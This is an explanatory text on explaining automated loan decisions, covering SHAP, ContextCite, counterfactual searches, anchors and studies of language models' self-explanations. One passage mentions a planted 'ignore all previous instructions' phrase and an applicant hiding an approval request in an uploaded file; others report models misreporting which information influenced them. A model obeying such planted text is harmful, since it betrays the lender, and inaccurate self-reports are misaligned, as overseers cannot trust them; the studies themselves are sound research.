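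SHAP is meant to divide up the difference between a case and a baseline, which it does correctly by construction, and not to predict the effect of small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to simple models such as linear ones, whose behaviour all these methods recover exactly. But SHAP scores can still mislead in practice, because an applicant who reads that her debts contributed 27.5 points will naturally assume that lower debts would have helped.

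Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They calculate how often this succeeds for a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate. About 20,000 runs catch over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. By the same formula, a single input needs only about five runs. Direct testing is therefore practical for the few facts that an applicant disputes, but less so for a search through thousands of pixels.

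### Finding the passages a language model relied on

A lender that gives a language model the whole application file may want to know which sentences led to a refusal. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls finding these sentences context attribution and distinguishes it from ordinary citation, which points to text that supports a statement whether or not the model used it. Suppose the model misreads a sentence about an on-time payment and writes that the applicant missed the payment. No sentence in the file supports that claim, but context attribution should still find the one the model misread.

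Their method, ContextCite, resembles LIME with sentences as the inputs:

1. Split the file into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, so that each has an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to write its original answer from what remains.
4. Repeat this, for example 32 times, and fit a weighted sum to the results.

The fitted formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

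where p is the probability of the original answer, v_i is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if not, and w_i is its importance score. The logarithm is there because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a sum. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 shortened versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

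To evaluate the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They tested two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 shortened versions, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives, including gradients and deleting each sentence in turn. Attention weights did almost as well for one model and poorly for the other, which supports the earlier doubts about reading them as explanations. ContextCite also identified planted instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions", as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. A lender could use it to catch an applicant who hides a request for approval in an uploaded document.

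Scoring sentences by deleting them one at a time can mislead when the file repeats a fact. If both the credit report and a clerk's note mention the missed payment, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, worry about the opposite error, in which repetition makes a fact look independently confirmed. Their score, RISE, measures how much information a passage provides about the output beyond what the rest of the text provides. In their motivating example, one person gives directions to a café and another repeats them, and they want the first to get a higher score. But they also prove that RISE gives exact duplicates zero each. For the loan, the explanation would then omit the decisive fact because the file mentions it twice. It is safer to group all mentions of the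 same fact and delete them together.

A related problem arises when the model already knows what a passage says. Deleting a page of well-known lending rules may not change the answer, because the model learned those rules in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this with ContextCite and three similar methods. They gave models extra training on a collection of computer security texts, then asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from elsewhere. For each method, agreement between the passage rankings before and after the extra training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also adapted the methods to predict which passages the model had already learned from. The best result was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5.

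Whether the change in rankings is an error depends on what the scores are meant to show. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage which supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has since learned the same facts. This seems too strict for a procedural explanation. A model that no longer needs a passage has changed, and a lower score correctly reflects that change. However, it is a mistake to conclude from a low score that the passage's content was irrelevant. The usual evaluations don't reveal this problem, because they also work by deleting text.

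Suppose an agent summarises the credit report early in its work and later refuses the loan on the basis of that summary. A method that analyses the whole transcript only once may identify the summary as important but miss the credit report behind it. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces the answer back to the earlier messages it depended on, then repeats the process for those messages until it reaches the original sources. Across four models with public weights, this raised the share of true sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

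### Asking the model what it relied on

Having the language model name its own sources would avoid the extra runs that all these methods require. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how well this works. They gave eleven leading models quiz questions together with a user's suggested answer, and instructed them to end each response with a line naming the information they had relied on. To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they removed it and asked the question four more times. When a model had first given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once without it, and as making no difference if the model repeated it at least three times.

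The hint tests in the previous section measured only omissions. Zhou and colleagues also count false credit, where a model says it was influenced by a suggestion that had no effect. Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also claimed influence in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. No model scored above 0.66 on a measure that weights both errors equally and gives 0.5 for guessing.

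Training can improve this. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on their own answers, after correcting the last line of each to match the result of the removal test, and the models' scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training one of these models to acknowledge the suggestion in its chain of thought did not have the same effect. It scored 0.74 in the chain of thought and 0.50 in the final answer, the only part a customer would normally see.

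Even after the better training, one of the models was wrong in about one case in six, mostly because it failed to distinguish agreeing with a source from depending on it. The improvement also depends on what the training covers, since training a model only on users' suggestions made it worse at reporting its use of other kinds of information. A lender that trained its model to report the influence of a branch manager's remark would still have to test whether the model reports its use of the credit file.

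## Generating counterfactuals

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a suggestion had influenced a language model by removing it and asking the question again. A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a test: "Without the missed payment, we would have approved your application." Choosing which altered file to test is difficult, because countless files would lead to an approval, and most differ from the applicant's in ways that had nothing to do with why she was refused.

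### The definition

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that meets two conditions. Changing every input in the set changes the decision, and changing only some of them does not. In symbols,

C(I′(E)) ≠ c, and C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ within E

where C is the system, c is its decision on the original file I, and I′(E) is the file with the inputs in E changed. They call a set causal if it meets the first condition and irreducible if it meets the second. "Causal" refers only to the software here. The missed payment can cause the refusal whether or not missed payments cause defaults.

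With three yes-or-no facts, we can test every possible removal from the applicant's file:

| Removed from her file | New score | Decision | Counterfactual explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 25 | Approve | Yes |
| Heavy debts | 30 | Approve | Yes |
| New job | 60 | Refuse | No, the decision stays the same |
| Missed payment and new job | 15 | Approve | No, the missed payment is enough |
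| Heavy debts and new job | 20 | Approve | No, the debts are enough |
| Missed payment and heavy debts | 10 | Approve | No, either one is enough |
| All three | 0 | Approve | No, for the same reason |

She therefore has two counterfactual explanations, each with one fact in it.

This definition takes the new value of each input as given. When an input is an amount, a single change can be larger than necessary. If an income of 2,300 would get an applicant the loan, an income of 10,000 probably would too, and both change only one input. The definition in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* addresses this by requiring the "closest possible world", the file that gives the other result with the smallest change to the values.

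### Removing evidence until the decision flips

In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost published a search that removes pieces of evidence until the decision changes. They designed it for documents, where it could find, for example, the words that had led a classifier to label a website as adult content. Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended it to other kinds of input. In outline, their version works like this:

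1. Remove each fact from the file on its own and record the new score.
2. Take the removal with the lowest score. If it changes the decision, check whether part of it would have been enough, and save the smallest part that is.
3. If it does not change the decision, combine it with each of the remaining facts and record those scores too.
4. Go back to step 2 with the lowest score not yet examined, and skip any combination that contains a saved explanation. Stop when no combinations are left, or after a set number of rounds (30 in the published version).

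For the applicant, the search first tries removing the missed payment (25 points), then the debts (30 points), and saves both. Removing the job leaves her at 60, and removing anything else along with it would include a fact already saved, so the search ends.

The search takes more steps if the lender is stricter. Suppose the threshold were 20. Removing the missed payment would still leave her with 25 points and a refusal, so the search would try removing it together with other facts. Without the missed payment and the debts she would have 10 points, and without the missed payment and the new job she would have 15. Removing either pair leads to an approval and removing any single fact does not, so both pairs are counterfactual explanations. Her new job, which made no difference at a threshold of 40, is now part of one of them.

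Taking the lowest scores first is a rule of thumb that works well on files with thousands of inputs, such as documents, where nobody could try every combination. But the search can run out of rounds before it reaches a combination of facts that have little effect separately.

To remove an income, the search has to substitute another value, as SHAP does, whereas it can simply delete a word from a document. If a bank's software flagged a credit card payment because it came from abroad, the substitute might be the cardholder's home country. Fernández-Loría and colleagues substitute averages in one credit example and get three explanations for the same refusal: the loan amount was above average, the income was below average, or both ends of the applicant's credit score range were below average. The last explanation needs two inputs because replacing only one end of the range would not have changed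 the decision.

Replacing an input with its average makes sense when a manager wants to know what was unusual about a case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that values typical of similar people who got credit may serve better when an applicant wants to know what would get her approved. They also let the user assign a cost to changing each input. The search then looks first for the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost, and an infinite cost excludes an input such as gender from the explanation. The choice of replacement values and costs can also hide things. For example, if gender did drive a decision, an explanation that excluded it would not show this.

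The method works less well for decisions that a system makes by default. The applicant's neighbour got his loan despite a missed payment and a new job, and removing evidence from his file could not turn that approval into a refusal. From the evidence in the file, the lender could say only that there wasn't enough against him. To find a counterfactual, the lender would have to add evidence, such as heavy debts, which would have given him a score of 70.

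### Searching for the nearest file

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell treat the search as an optimisation problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they look for the file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original file, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed file, y′ is the output we want, and d measures how far the changed file is from the original. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises large changes, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the software solves the problem for one value of λ, then keeps raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target.

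To find a counterfactual, the software follows gradients, as it does when training a network, but it adjusts the data instead of the model's weights. The search can get stuck at a file that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the researchers repeat it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

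where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, meaning the typical gap between a person's value and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ widely on that input. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain.

One of their experiments shows how much depends on this formula. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against black students. The network gave one student a score of −0.77, where 0 is average, and the researchers asked what would have to change for the score to be 0.

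| | Earlier grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's actual record | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Nearest by squared distance in raw units | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Nearest by squared distance, scaled to the spread of each input | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Nearest by absolute distance, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

In raw units, a change of two grade points counted as smaller than a change of five exam points, so the search returned a grade average of 5.3, which the usual four-point scale doesn't allow. Scaling the units fixed this, and using the absolute distance left the grade average unchanged. The data record race as 0 or 1, but the first search returned −0.3, so the researchers ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and kept the closer answer.

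With the recommended distance, the counterfactuals for both black students in the results include a change of race, while those for the three white students change only the exam score. This is good evidence that the network's predictions for the two black students depended on race. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. Similarly, "you would have been approved without the missed payment" doesn't show that the applicant's debts played no part.

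The formula also targets a particular score, while a lender cares about which side of the threshold the score falls on. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, the researchers aimed for a score of 0.5 and reported changes that gave 0.51, which is close enough for an illustration. But if a lender that refuses at 40 aimed for exactly 40, every counterfactual would describe another refusal.

Gradients don't help with the lender's points table, because the score moves in jumps. Cutting the applicant's debt payments slightly leaves her at 70 points, which doesn't show whether the search is moving in the right direction. For models with such jumps, including those built from decision trees, developers commonly use evolutionary methods. These alter many candidate files at random, keep the most promising and alter those again.

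### How the distance measure picks the answer

The lender's debt condition depends on two amounts, the applicant's debt payments and her income. Suppose she pays 920 a month towards her debts from an income of 2,000, which is 46%. She would meet the 40% limit if her payments fell to 800 or her income rose to 2,300. Either change would lower her score to 30 and get her the loan, and the distance measure determines which one the software reports.

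| How the software measures distance | Payments down by 120 | Income up by 300 | Reported as nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw amounts | 120 | 300 | Lower payments |
| Percentage of her current figure | 13% | 15% | Lower payments |
| MAD, if it is 200 for payments and 600 for income | 0.6 | 0.5 | Higher income |

Minimising squared distance in raw amounts gives a fourth answer, with payments of about 817 and an income of about 2,041, because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones. This answer is harder to explain than the others and suggests that she needed to change two things.

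All of these answers are true. They differ in what counts as a small change, which is partly a matter of judgment. An applicant who reads only that she needed a higher income may not realise that slightly lower payments would also have been enough.

Comparing an amount with a yes-or-no fact is harder still. In the invented population used for the importance scores, 20% of applicants have missed a payment. Since more than half have the same value, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula would divide by it. Somebody has to decide how large a change in income or debt payments is equivalent to a missed payment before the software can calculate whether a clean payment record is nearer than lower debts.

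### Plausible changes and several answers

The closest counterfactual may describe a case that could never occur. The method that finds counterfactuals for loans can also find adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, that change the label a network gives it. Wachter and colleagues point out that these are counterfactuals under a suitable distance measure. The perturbations seem to work because the altered image lies slightly outside the range of real images. They show that the network is fragile but not which features of the original picture led to its label. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original case.

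A counterfactual loan file can be impossible. For example, if the lender's file records reminder letters, removing a missed payment but keeping the letter about it produces a file that no applicant could have. One remedy is to check whether each candidate file is plausible and report only those that are. Another is to change linked inputs, such as income and occupation, together. Both usually make the reported change larger, because the file closest to the original may be implausible.

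Developers also have to weigh the size of the changes against their number. One big change is easier to remember than four small ones, but it may be further from the person's actual situation. No formula settles this for every reader, which is a good argument for giving more than one answer. The applicant could receive three:

- The lender would have approved her without the missed payment.
- It would have approved her with debt payments of 800 instead of 920.
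- It would have approved her with an income of 2,300 instead of 2,000.

A search for the three nearest files would not produce this list, because it might return payments of 800, 799 and 798. The search therefore has to favour answers that differ from each other. Wachter and colleagues get some variety by keeping the different results of their random starts. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal and colleagues published in 2020, explicitly searches for varied answers. It is a heuristic, so its answers are not guaranteed to be the best ones.

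### How hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual

For many models, there is probably no efficient method for finding the nearest counterfactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results and adds new ones. A method is efficient if the time it takes grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

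| Model | Finding one counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Easy, and so is listing all of them |
| Weighted sum with a threshold | Easy |
| Monotonic model | Easy, but listing all of them is hard |
| Neural network with the common ReLU units | Hard |
| Comparison with the most similar past cases | Hard for yes-or-no inputs |
| Several models or trees combined | Hard |

In a monotonic model, raising an input can only push the decision in one direction. The lender's table is an example, because an extra risk factor never lowers the score. This allows a simple search that removes all three of the applicant's risk factors, which gives 0 points, and puts them back one at a time. Putting back the new job gives her 10 points, and adding the debts gives her 25, so both can stay. The missed payment would take her to 70, so it stays out and is the explanation. If the missed payment had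 gone back first, the explanation would have been the debts instead. The search needs only one run per fact, but it doesn't always find the shortest explanation.

Extra requirements can make it hard to find a counterfactual that would otherwise be easy to find. For example, finding one for a weighted sum becomes hard if the counterfactual must also pass a plausibility check done by a neural network. Artelt and colleagues also report that, for ReLU networks, it is hard to find a counterfactual that stays valid when the model changes slightly.

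In theory, finding a nearly optimal counterfactual is also hard. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless those famous problems turn out to be easy, no efficient method can guarantee a solution close to the best one by Wachter's measure, even if "close" allows it to be worse by an exponentially large factor. The proof covers neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees and models that compare similar cases, as long as the inputs are yes-or-no facts.

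These results concern the worst cases, and ordinary loan files may be much easier. They also barely cover amounts such as income. A lender also rarely needs to search for long explanations. A file with 60 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion billion combinations, but there are only 1,830 ways to change one or two of the facts. A lender can try all 1,830 on any model, and if one of them changes the decision, the shortest explanation has at most two facts. Trying every change of up to three facts takes about 36,000 runs.

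For larger searches, Artelt and colleagues suggest settling for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. That seems right for most letters to customers. But a lender using a heuristic shouldn't write "the smallest change that would have led to an approval", because it doesn't know whether that is true. It could instead write "one change that would have led to an approval", which it can check.

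### Counterfactuals for text generators

A language model's text can differ between runs, so it isn't obvious what would count as flipping the output. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the evidence-removal search to this case.

They illustrate the problem with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". An older model, GPT-2, wrote 100 stories from it, and a program that rates how positive or negative a text is scored each one. The stories were mostly negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, though many stories were still negative. A counterfactual therefore has to be about how often something happens, or about an average. Their method works as follows:

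1. Choose the characteristic to explain, such as a negative tone, and a classifier that detects it.
2. Run the prompt many times, classify the outputs and combine the results into one score. Continue if the score is above a chosen threshold.
3. Replace one piece of the prompt with underscores, run it the same number of times and compute the new score. Do this for every piece.
4. Save each piece whose absence brings the score below the threshold. Then try combinations of the remaining pieces, smaller ones first.

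The pieces can be words, sentences or whole documents. The score can be an average or, if even rare failures matter, the share of outputs with the characteristic.

The researchers tried this on two small models with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In one study, the models wrote news stories from headlines and a classifier rated the stories' political leaning. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate led to right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs for each model. Masking "RFK" cut the number to 3 for Llama. For OLMo, masking "Trump" cut it to 0, but masking the word "to" also cut it to 1.

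The last result is a reason for caution, since the gap in the sentence may have confused the model, or ten runs may have been too few. Suppose a model refuses an applicant in 60% of runs and a certain word in her file has no influence. Ten runs without that word will produce fewer than five refusals about one time in six. If the file has ten such words, there is roughly an 84% chance that at least one will look like an explanation. With 100 runs per word, the chance of a false result for any one word drops to about 2%.

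Goethals and colleagues pooled the explanations and found better evidence that the words in them affect what OLMo writes. They took the 20 words that appeared most consistently and selected 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories from 49.8% of these headlines, compared with 38.3% of headlines chosen at random. The figure fell to 31.4% after the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms.

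Their other tests show smaller gains. For toxic language, they built new prompts around five words from the explanations, and 3.0% of the outputs were toxic. Using words from the full text of the most harmful prompts gave 2.3%, and the difference is too small to say that the explanations helped. For longer prompts, they rephrased the sentences that the explanations had identified as the cause of a negative tone. The average negativity score fell from 0.39 to 0.28, but rephrasing random sentences also lowered it to 0.31.

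The method can't explain behaviour that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model favours one side whatever people ask it, masking words won't change the result and the search will return nothing. An empty result still suggests that the cause lies in the model.

Generating counterfactuals is simpler for a lender that uses a language model to decide on loans than in these experiments, because the classifier only has to detect whether the answer is "approve" or "refuse". Goethals and colleagues call such direct decisions an important use that researchers have barely explored. The natural pieces to mask would be the facts in the file, and the lender should mask all mentions of a fact together, as with importance scores for text.

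### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take much less work. This is also the easiest kind of self-explanation to test, because a counterfactual is already a prediction about how the model would answer a related input. The test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* needs an observer to turn an explanation into such predictions.

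Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The models had to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could collect each model's prediction for every possible combination (1,600 to 1,936 per task) and find the nearest counterfactual for every case. They then asked the model for a change that would reverse its prediction, and tested the change in a new conversation so that the earlier answer could not influence the result.

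When the models were simply asked for a counterfactual, their changes nearly always reversed the prediction but were far too large. All of o3's changes reversed its predictions, but on average they went further than necessary by 16% of the full range of the data for incomes, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. When asked what would make a house cost over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers were the nearest counterfactual.

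When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models often made changes that were too small. For incomes, the share of changes that succeeded fell from 97% to 36% on average. The successful changes were close to the nearest counterfactual, but no model found the exact nearest one in more than 32% of cases on any task.

In the loan example, a model of this kind might output that it would have approved the applicant with no missed payments, no debts and ten years in her job. That is probably true but explains almost nothing. If prompted for the smallest change, it might output that payments of 900 instead of 920 would have been enough. This more helpful-sounding answer is false if the model applies the lender's limit, because 900 is 45% of her income, which is still above the limit.

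Mayne and colleagues looked into why the models failed. The likely problem is that models are bad at predicting their own behaviour. In the 30 reasoning texts the researchers read, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to predict its own answers, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the prediction. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable predictions weren't the main reason for failure, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic doesn't explain the stronger models' failures either, since o3 always picked the closest of four files.

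Newer research is more encouraging about one part of the task, editing a text so that the model's own judgment of it changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to do this. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and how the two sentences in a pair were related. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and their edits fell more often on the words that people had marked as important.

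The two findings are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, but in free text nobody can work out the smallest edit that would have succeeded. A model can often reverse its judgment of a film review by swapping "terrible" for "great" without knowing the smallest change that would reverse it, which is what a loan applicant needs to know. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at finding that smallest change, though their models are now more than a year old and newer ones may do better.

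The prompt also affects the counterfactuals a model generates. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to first identify the key words behind their judgment and then change them, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked. But these edits reversed the judgment less often. A developer who compared only how sensible the explanations looked would have chosen the less faithful ones.

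A lender can still use a model's suggested counterfactuals as starting points for a search, and exaggerated ones are especially useful. Suppose the model suggests changing an applicant's record to no missed payments, debt payments of 500 and three years in the job, and a test confirms that it would then approve her. The lender can restore her real time in the job, then her real debt payments, and run the model again after each change. If the refusal returns only when the missed payment is restored, the lender has learned that the model would have approved her without it.

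### Running the counterfactual

Whoever finds the counterfactual, a lender should run it before sending it to anyone. The check takes four steps:

1. Run the original file with the rule and threshold in force on the day, and confirm the refusal.
2. Change only the inputs named in the explanation, to exactly the values it gives, and confirm the approval.
3. If the explanation names several inputs, try every smaller combination of them. Each should still lead to a refusal.
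4. If the explanation gives an amount, try a slightly smaller change. With an income of 2,299 instead of 2,300, the applicant's payments come to 40.02% and she is still refused, so 2,300 is not an exaggeration.

The tester should change the recorded amounts and let the software work out the conditions from them. For example, payments in the exact mixed answer are 40% of income, but the rounded figures of 817 in payments and 2,041 in income put them slightly above 40%, so an applicant with those figures would still have heavy debts. A tester who only switched off the debt condition would miss this mistake.

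If the system's output varies, the tester needs to run each step many times and compare how often the model refuses the applicant. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can change their answers for trivial reasons, such as a missing comma, and that even asking for an explanation can affect how well they do the task. The tester should therefore also make a few irrelevant edits of about the same size as the one being tested, and count the refusals for those. If removing a comma gets the applicant approved as often as removing the missed payment does, the missed payment doesn't explain her refusal.

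## Comparing highlights with counterfactuals: sufficient and necessary elements

A counterfactual can pass all these checks and still seem to contradict the importance scores for the same decision. The applicant's new job has an importance score of 10 points, but neither of her counterfactuals includes it. The apparent conflict disappears if the importance scores explain her refusal instead of her points, because the job then scores zero.

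Even when importance scores and counterfactuals both explain the refusal, the scores can leave out something the counterfactuals show. Suppose the lender lowered its threshold from 40 to 15. A missed payment alone scores 20 and heavy debts alone score 15, so either would now be enough for a refusal, and removing only one would not change the decision.

| | Threshold of 40 | Threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|
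| What guarantees her refusal | M and D together | M alone, or D alone |
| What would have led to an approval | Removing M, or removing D | Removing both M and D |
| Importance for her points (M, D, J) | 32.5, 27.5, 10 | 32.5, 27.5, 10 |
| Importance for her refusal (M, D, J) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Both sets of scores are Shapley values against a baseline with no risk factors. Adding the second of M and D causes the refusal at a threshold of 40, while adding the first is enough at 15. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the averages are the same at both thresholds. If the missed payment turned out to be somebody else's, correcting the record would get her the loan at 40 but not at 15, and the scores don't show this difference.

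### Three small examples

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* bases its argument against importance scores on examples in which a system has three yes-or-no inputs, all equal to 1, and acts if its score is at least 1. The baseline for every input is zero.

In the first example,

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The total is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the highest value but can't change the decision, because it adds points only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is already enough to reach 1. The only counterfactual is to remove A₁ and A₂ together. Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score corrects the ranking, giving 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

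If the score is A₁A₂ instead, the values for the decision are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But removing either A₁ or A₂ now reverses the decision, so there are two counterfactuals with one input each.

The last example has a stranger formula:

score = A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

This system acts when all three inputs are present, or when A₁ or A₂ is present alone. When all three are present, removing any one stops the action, so each input is a counterfactual explanation by itself. The values for A₁, A₂ and A₃ are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Of the six orders in which the inputs can be added, A₃ triggers the action in two, stops it in two and makes no difference in two, so its average contribution is zero.

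No lender would write that rule on purpose, but models can learn from data interactions in which the same fact counts for a decision in some cases and against it in others.

### Loans, Facebook pages and donations

Fernández-Loría and colleagues then used real data on 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, a platform where people lend to each other. They trained a model to predict defaults from 12 inputs, and their simulated lender refused anyone with a predicted risk above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four of the refusals they examined. Two of these refusals looked alike in the SHAP chart, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15. The only explanation they shared was that the loan amount was above average.

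For the refusal with 15 explanations, the researchers considered only the loan amount and the income. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either would have led to an approval. When the researchers made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, an approval required changing both, but the weights stayed at 0.5. The result for the invented lender's two thresholds therefore also occurs in real data.

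They also replaced the averages with values predicted from each applicant's other details, using a model of approved applicants. The loan amount then disappeared from the explanations, and a low income became the only explanation for three of the four refusals. The amount probably disappeared because the other details included the monthly instalment, which almost determines the amount when every loan has the same interest rate and length. One amount was $12,372 above the average but only $1 above the prediction. The researchers instead conclude that the amounts were normal for similar applicants, but replacing values this way can hide any input that another input duplicates.

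The Facebook study covered 587,745 Americans and 10,822 pages they could "Like". A simulated advertiser used the Likes to find people over 50 and targeted the 1% with the highest scores. One person it targeted was 34 and had liked 64 pages. The researchers ran SHAP five times, with 4,100 samples each, to find the three pages that mattered most. Only Paul McCartney's page was on the list every time. It took eight times as many samples to get a stable list. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second to find five pages, including McCartney's and Elvis Presley's. Removing his Like from any one of them would have been enough to spare him the advertisement.

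This instability comes from sampling, so it is a fault of the software's default settings more than of Shapley values. The counterfactual method gives the same answer every time, but only because it always searches in the same order. Someone who sees five of the possible explanations may not realise there are others.

In the last study, a veterans' charity chose which households to write to by multiplying two predictions, the chance of a donation and its likely size. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of donation size, yet it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write. Being a male veteran ranked among the top SHAP features but appeared in none of the counterfactuals. This comparison is less even than the other two, since the SHAP values explain the separate predictions and the counterfactuals explain the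 decision. It is still realistic, because a company that uses several models may well have SHAP reports for each model but not for the decision.

### Anchors

The table for the two thresholds also contains a sufficient set, a kind of explanation distinct from both weights and counterfactuals. A sufficient set is a set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. At a threshold of 40, the missed payment and the heavy debts form such a set, because no other fact about the applicant could have reversed the decision against her.

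Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a way to find approximately sufficient sets for any model. An anchor is a rule that holds for the case and whose precision reaches a chosen level τ:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

Here x is the case, f is the model, and z is an altered copy of the case that keeps the facts named in rule A fixed. In one example, a model rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". For a model of Lending Club loans, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, an anchor does not assign weights to the individual inputs.

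The search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every file.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one fact from the case at a time.
3. For each candidate, generate files that satisfy it, run the model on them and count how often the decision stays the same. Concentrate the runs on the candidates that compete for the top places.
4. Keep the best ten and extend them in the same way. Among the rules that are precise enough, return the one that applies to the most files.

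With the published settings, the search looks for a rule that preserves the decision in at least 95% of the generated files, and it allows a 5% chance that the true precision is lower. In the invented population, 20% of applicants have missed a payment and 40% have heavy debts, and the lender would refuse only 40% of the files with a missed payment. The applicant's anchor is therefore the missed payment and the heavy debts together, which has a precision of 100% and applies to 8% of applicants.

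The guarantee depends on how the software generates the files. If 96% of applicants had heavy debts, the missed payment alone would qualify as an anchor, with a precision of 96%. That rule would be wrong for everyone who missed a payment but had low debts, including the neighbour, who got the loan. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) points out that an anchor's precision is an average over all the files it covers, so the rule can fail completely for some of them. It also notes that the search may miss the shortest rule.

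Anchors also become long when a case is close to the threshold. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the twelve facts on his file. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three datasets with three types of model. Across these tests, anchors correctly predicted the model's output for 93.4% to 99.7% of the new cases they covered, and the average anchor covered 1.1% to 28.6% of the new cases.

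### Logic-based reasons

Another approach removes the margin of error. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, translate the model into logical constraints and put questions to a solver, a program that can prove whether any file meets a given set of conditions. A set of inputs X is sufficient for the decision c if

for every possible file x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then f(x) = c

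where v_i is the applicant's value for input i. Researchers call a sufficient set with nothing superfluous in it an abductive explanation.

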